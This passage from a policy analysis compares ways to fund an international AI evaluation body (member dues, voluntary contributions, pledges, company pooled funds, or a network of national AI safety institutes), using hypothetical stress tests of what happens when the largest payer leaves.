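The fund could also copy the Global Environment Facility, where a decision needs the support of 60% of the countries and of donors who supply 60% of the money. Neither donors nor recipients can overrule the other. The same rule would be dangerous for an inspectorate, because under WHO's scale the United States and China together owe 42% of the dues, enough to block any decision.

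### A stress test: the largest payer leaves

The figures below are an illustration. They describe a hypothetical evaluator that costs $200 million a year and loses its largest payer under three different arrangements:

- **All dues.** No member pays more than 22%.
- **Mixed.** Dues provide a quarter of the income and voluntary contributions three quarters. The largest payer gives 22% of the dues ($11 million) and a third of the voluntary money ($50 million).
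- **Three-year pledges.** The largest payer gives 36%, the American share of the Global Fund's latest round.

The evaluator also has a reserve equal to twelve months of spending, as Velasco and colleagues recommend for capacity funds.

| | All dues | Mixed | Three-year pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly loss | $44 million | $61 million | $72 million |
| When the loss begins | At once | At once | At the next round, if the payer honours its pledge |
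| Extra that the others must pay to fill the gap | 28% | 44% | 56% |
| How long a $200 million reserve covers the loss | 4 years 6 months | 3 years 3 months | 2 years 9 months |

The 44% understates how hard the gap is to fill in the mixed arrangement, because the evaluator can compel only the remaining members' dues, which come to $39 million. If donors refused to give more, those dues would have to rise to $100 million, more than two and a half times as much.

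Pledges give the most warning, but only if donors pay them. If donors paid about 76% of their pledges, the Global Fund's rate for its seventh round, the evaluator would receive $152 million a year, leaving it $48 million short even if no donor left. That is less than the $156 million it would be owed after losing its largest payer under the all-dues arrangement. Dues also arrive late, however. If the remaining members paid 88% of what they owed, roughly the rate at WHO without the United States, the evaluator would have $137 million.

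Building a reserve equal to a full year's budget would take ten years if every payer contributed 10% extra, ignoring interest. If the largest payer stopped paying after three years, the evaluator would have saved only $60 million. That would replace the lost contributions for 16 months under the all-dues arrangement, 12 months under the mixed one and 10 months under pledges.

A smaller reserve may therefore be more realistic. Covering two years of the largest payer's share would take $88 million if the evaluator is funded by dues, $122 million under the mixed arrangement and $144 million if it is funded by pledges. Members could raise the money before the evaluator starts work, when they are most eager for it to succeed.

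### If every voluntary contribution stopped

Curl's test is harsher, because a body passes only if its core functions would survive the loss of all voluntary money. The evaluator funded by dues passes, since it would lose nothing. The one with mixed funding would keep $50 million a year, and its reserve could replace the rest for 16 months. The one funded by pledges would have only its reserve, which would last a year. Among existing organisations, the International Organization for Migration would do almost as badly, because voluntary contributions made up 95% of its 2024 budget.

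Whether the mixed evaluator passes depends on which functions count as core. It would pass if $50 million could pay for testing the most capable models and publishing the results. Members should list the core functions in the treaty, because managers could otherwise define them as whatever the dues covered.

Curl's test also assumes that dues will arrive, and the American default at WHO shows that they may not. A stricter test would remove all the voluntary money and the largest member's dues. Under that test, the evaluator funded by dues would keep $156 million and the mixed one $39 million. An evaluator with $200 million of dues should therefore limit its core work to $156 million and spend the remaining $44 million on projects it could stop quickly. WHO's 78% model is similar, but WHO adopted it only after the United States announced its departure.

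### When the evaluator criticises a funder

Suppose the evaluator finds that its largest payer has hidden a dangerous training run. Under the all-dues arrangement, the payer would have to default on $44 million in dues to punish the evaluator, and could eventually lose its vote. Under the mixed arrangement, it could cancel its $50 million gift, which is 82% of its funding, without breaking any rules, and keep its vote by continuing to pay $11 million in dues.

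With three-year pledges, the evaluator's financial risk depends on when it publishes. If it publishes soon after a pledging round, the payer cannot refuse a new pledge for more than two years, although it could still withhold an instalment. If the evaluator publishes just before a round, it risks losing $72 million a year. Managers would then be tempted to hold back the report until donors had pledged. A fixed publication deadline, such as 60 days after the inspection ends, would make this harder.

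The same problem arises when an assessor makes a finding against the company that pays it. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, compare this with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that overlooked signs of fraud at Enron while auditing the company and earning millions from it in consulting fees. They propose a common fund to which each leading AI company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million. The fund would choose and pay the assessors.

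This would stop a company from dismissing an assessor it disliked, but the company could still leave the fund. If four companies each paid $50 million towards the $200 million evaluator, the evaluator would lose more money when one company left than it would if the largest state left under the all-dues arrangement. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for the United States, in which a federal clearinghouse would assign auditors to companies. Its industry fees would be opt-in, so companies could stop paying there too.

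Some companies may accept pooled funding. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* reports that Anthropic has called for it, along with qualified independent evaluators. Companies might withdraw their support after a bad evaluation, so governments should make the payments compulsory while companies are still willing to make them.

Secure income does not remove every conflict of interest. Koivula and Tlaie note that assessors may own shares in an AI company where they used to work, or hope for a job at one they are assessing. They propose rotating assessors and giving them a protected way to report interference. An evaluator funded entirely by governments would need these rules too. It could also lose a government's dues if a company persuaded that government to defend it against an unfavorable finding.

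### Which money should come first?

Founders of an evaluator could start small with dues, start quickly with voluntary money, or begin with a group of willing states.

**Starting small with dues** limits the damage if any one member leaves. If the evaluator cost $20 million a year, its largest payer would owe $4.4 million, which another government could easily replace. But $20 million would not buy much testing, and if members raised dues by 20% every two years, as WHO's recently have, the budget would take 26 years to reach $200 million. The founding treaty would have to include a faster schedule.

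An AI body can start work sooner if its first funding is voluntary. Harris and Deb want philanthropists to give tens of millions of dollars for the first three years of an interim AI institution. It would employ 50 to 60 experts to help governments write compatible rules, and the UN could later take it over. Governments would have more time to agree on permanent funding, but would still need to do so before the donations ran out.

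Harris and Deb take inspiration from Ted Turner, the American media owner who gave $1 billion to UN causes in 1997, when the United States was withholding more than $1 billion in dues. His gift helped UN programmes but did not settle the American debt. A smaller gift he offered in 2000 is a better model for moving from donations to dues, because members had already agreed on what would happen when it ended. It was $34 million to cover a one-year gap while the UN lowered the ceiling on American dues from 25% to 22%.

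WHO's experience shows how hard the move is without such an agreement. Its members set a target of covering 50% of the core budget with dues. Four years and two increases later, dues excluding the United States cover about 26%, and each further increase needs another vote. At WHO's pace, the mixed evaluator would take eight years to replace half its voluntary money and 16 years, with eight increases, to replace all of it.

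Governments could avoid these repeated votes by approving the whole transition at the start. Dues might cover 25% of the budget in the first year and rise by 15 percentage points a year until they covered all of it in the sixth. Donors would reduce their gifts at the same rate. The largest member's dues would rise from $11 million to $44 million in five years, and its parliament could still refuse to pay. But opponents who wanted to stop the increases would have to break an agreement, whereas at WHO they only have to block the next increase.

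**A club of willing states** could start with funding from dues, without waiting for the United States or China to join. Suppose Japan, Germany, Britain, France, Italy, Canada, South Korea and Australia founded the $200 million evaluator and split the cost using the UN scale. Japan would pay the most, about $46 million. If Japan left, the club would lose roughly as much money as the all-dues evaluator would if the United States left, but Japan has a much better record of paying international dues.

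The club could also criticise the leading AI companies more easily, because most of them are based in countries that would not be paying for it. For the same reason, it would have no legal right to enter their laboratories, and its main leverage would be access to its members' markets.

A small club of countries would suit joint research better than the UN. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* argues that a few like-minded, technologically advanced countries might run a CERN-like AI project more effectively. Members could share the project's computers without needing access to anyone else's laboratory.

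### The case for having no common budget

Governments could also leave evaluation to a network of national institutes, each with its own budget. Carnegie Endowment (2024) observed that the search for a single international AI institution had already faded because the problems and the parties involved were so varied. No government can threaten to withhold money from such a network, and its members do not have to agree on a work programme, so one can study cyberattacks while another studies chatbots.

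The network has also kept the United States as a member while the Trump administration was leaving many other international bodies. The American institute hosted a network meeting in San Diego in December 2025, according to NIST (2026), the US standards agency. That was a month before the United States formally left WHO. US membership probably survived partly because it cost little and did not require the administration to accept anyone else's decisions.

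All ten founding members still belonged to the network in July 2026, when it completed its first joint guidance for outside evaluators. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the guidance covers how to choose tests, compare results and draw out a model's full abilities. New institutes can learn from this work without waiting for a treaty. Germany decided in June 2026 to create a new institute, according to Wählisch's *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (2026).

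National institutes may also get better access to companies. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, argue that companies probably share unreleased models with the British and American institutes partly because those two governments have power over the companies. A company might share less if it expected ten governments to see the results, and some results could help an attacker. They therefore advise against giving the whole network access to unreleased models.

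The network still has costs, and Adan and colleagues found that the British and American governments were doing most of the organising and paying for it. Their paper recommends joint funding for a small secretariat and for members that cannot afford to take part, through voluntary contributions at first and perhaps a dues formula later. *Safer together*, published by the OECD's AI policy site, also calls for a secretariat, which would have to raise money for the network.

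A secretariat could be funded without creating a new dependence on one payer. If it cost $3 million a year and ten members split the cost equally, each would pay $300,000. If one left, the other nine could cover its share by each paying about $33,000 more a year.

An institute's departure would harm the network more than the loss of its contribution to the secretariat's budget. If the American institute had left in 2024, the network would have lost only 7% of the British and American institutes' combined funding, but it could also have lost its best access to most of the leading AI companies.

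Lack of independence remains the network's greatest weakness. NIST says the American institute will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. A British institute could publish a critical finding about an American company without risking any American funding, but the company could then stop sharing unreleased models with it. China is not a member, so the network could not verify compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

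The institutes could still develop the methods that such an agreement would need. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on the technical capacity to verify AI agreements. The institutes could begin with their existing budgets, and a treaty body could later adopt the methods that worked.
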